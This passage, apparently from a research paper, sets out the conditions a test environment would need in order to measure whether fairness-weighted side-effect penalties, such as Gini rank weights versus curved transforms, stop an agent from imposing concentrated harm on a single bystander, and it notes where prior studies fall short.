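The task also has to reward the agent for sacrificing someone. Job Scheduling tests nearly the opposite, since selfish agents there give almost everything to one user and leave the rest with very little. A test of concentrated harm should let the agent earn more by imposing a large loss on one bystander, but also let it spread a larger total loss across several or give up some task reward. The potential victim should change from episode to episode so that the agent can't just learn to protect one person. The number of unharmed bystanders should vary too, because Gini weights give a lone victim less protection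 as the group grows.

None of these four studies meets all of these conditions. They all concern users or groups that the system is meant to serve, and none includes a side-effect penalty that competes with a separate task reward. The side-effect experiments described earlier don't meet all the conditions either, because they didn't test rank weights against a curved transform. Alamdari and colleagues compared averages with worst cases, and Yang and colleagues used an equally weighted sum.
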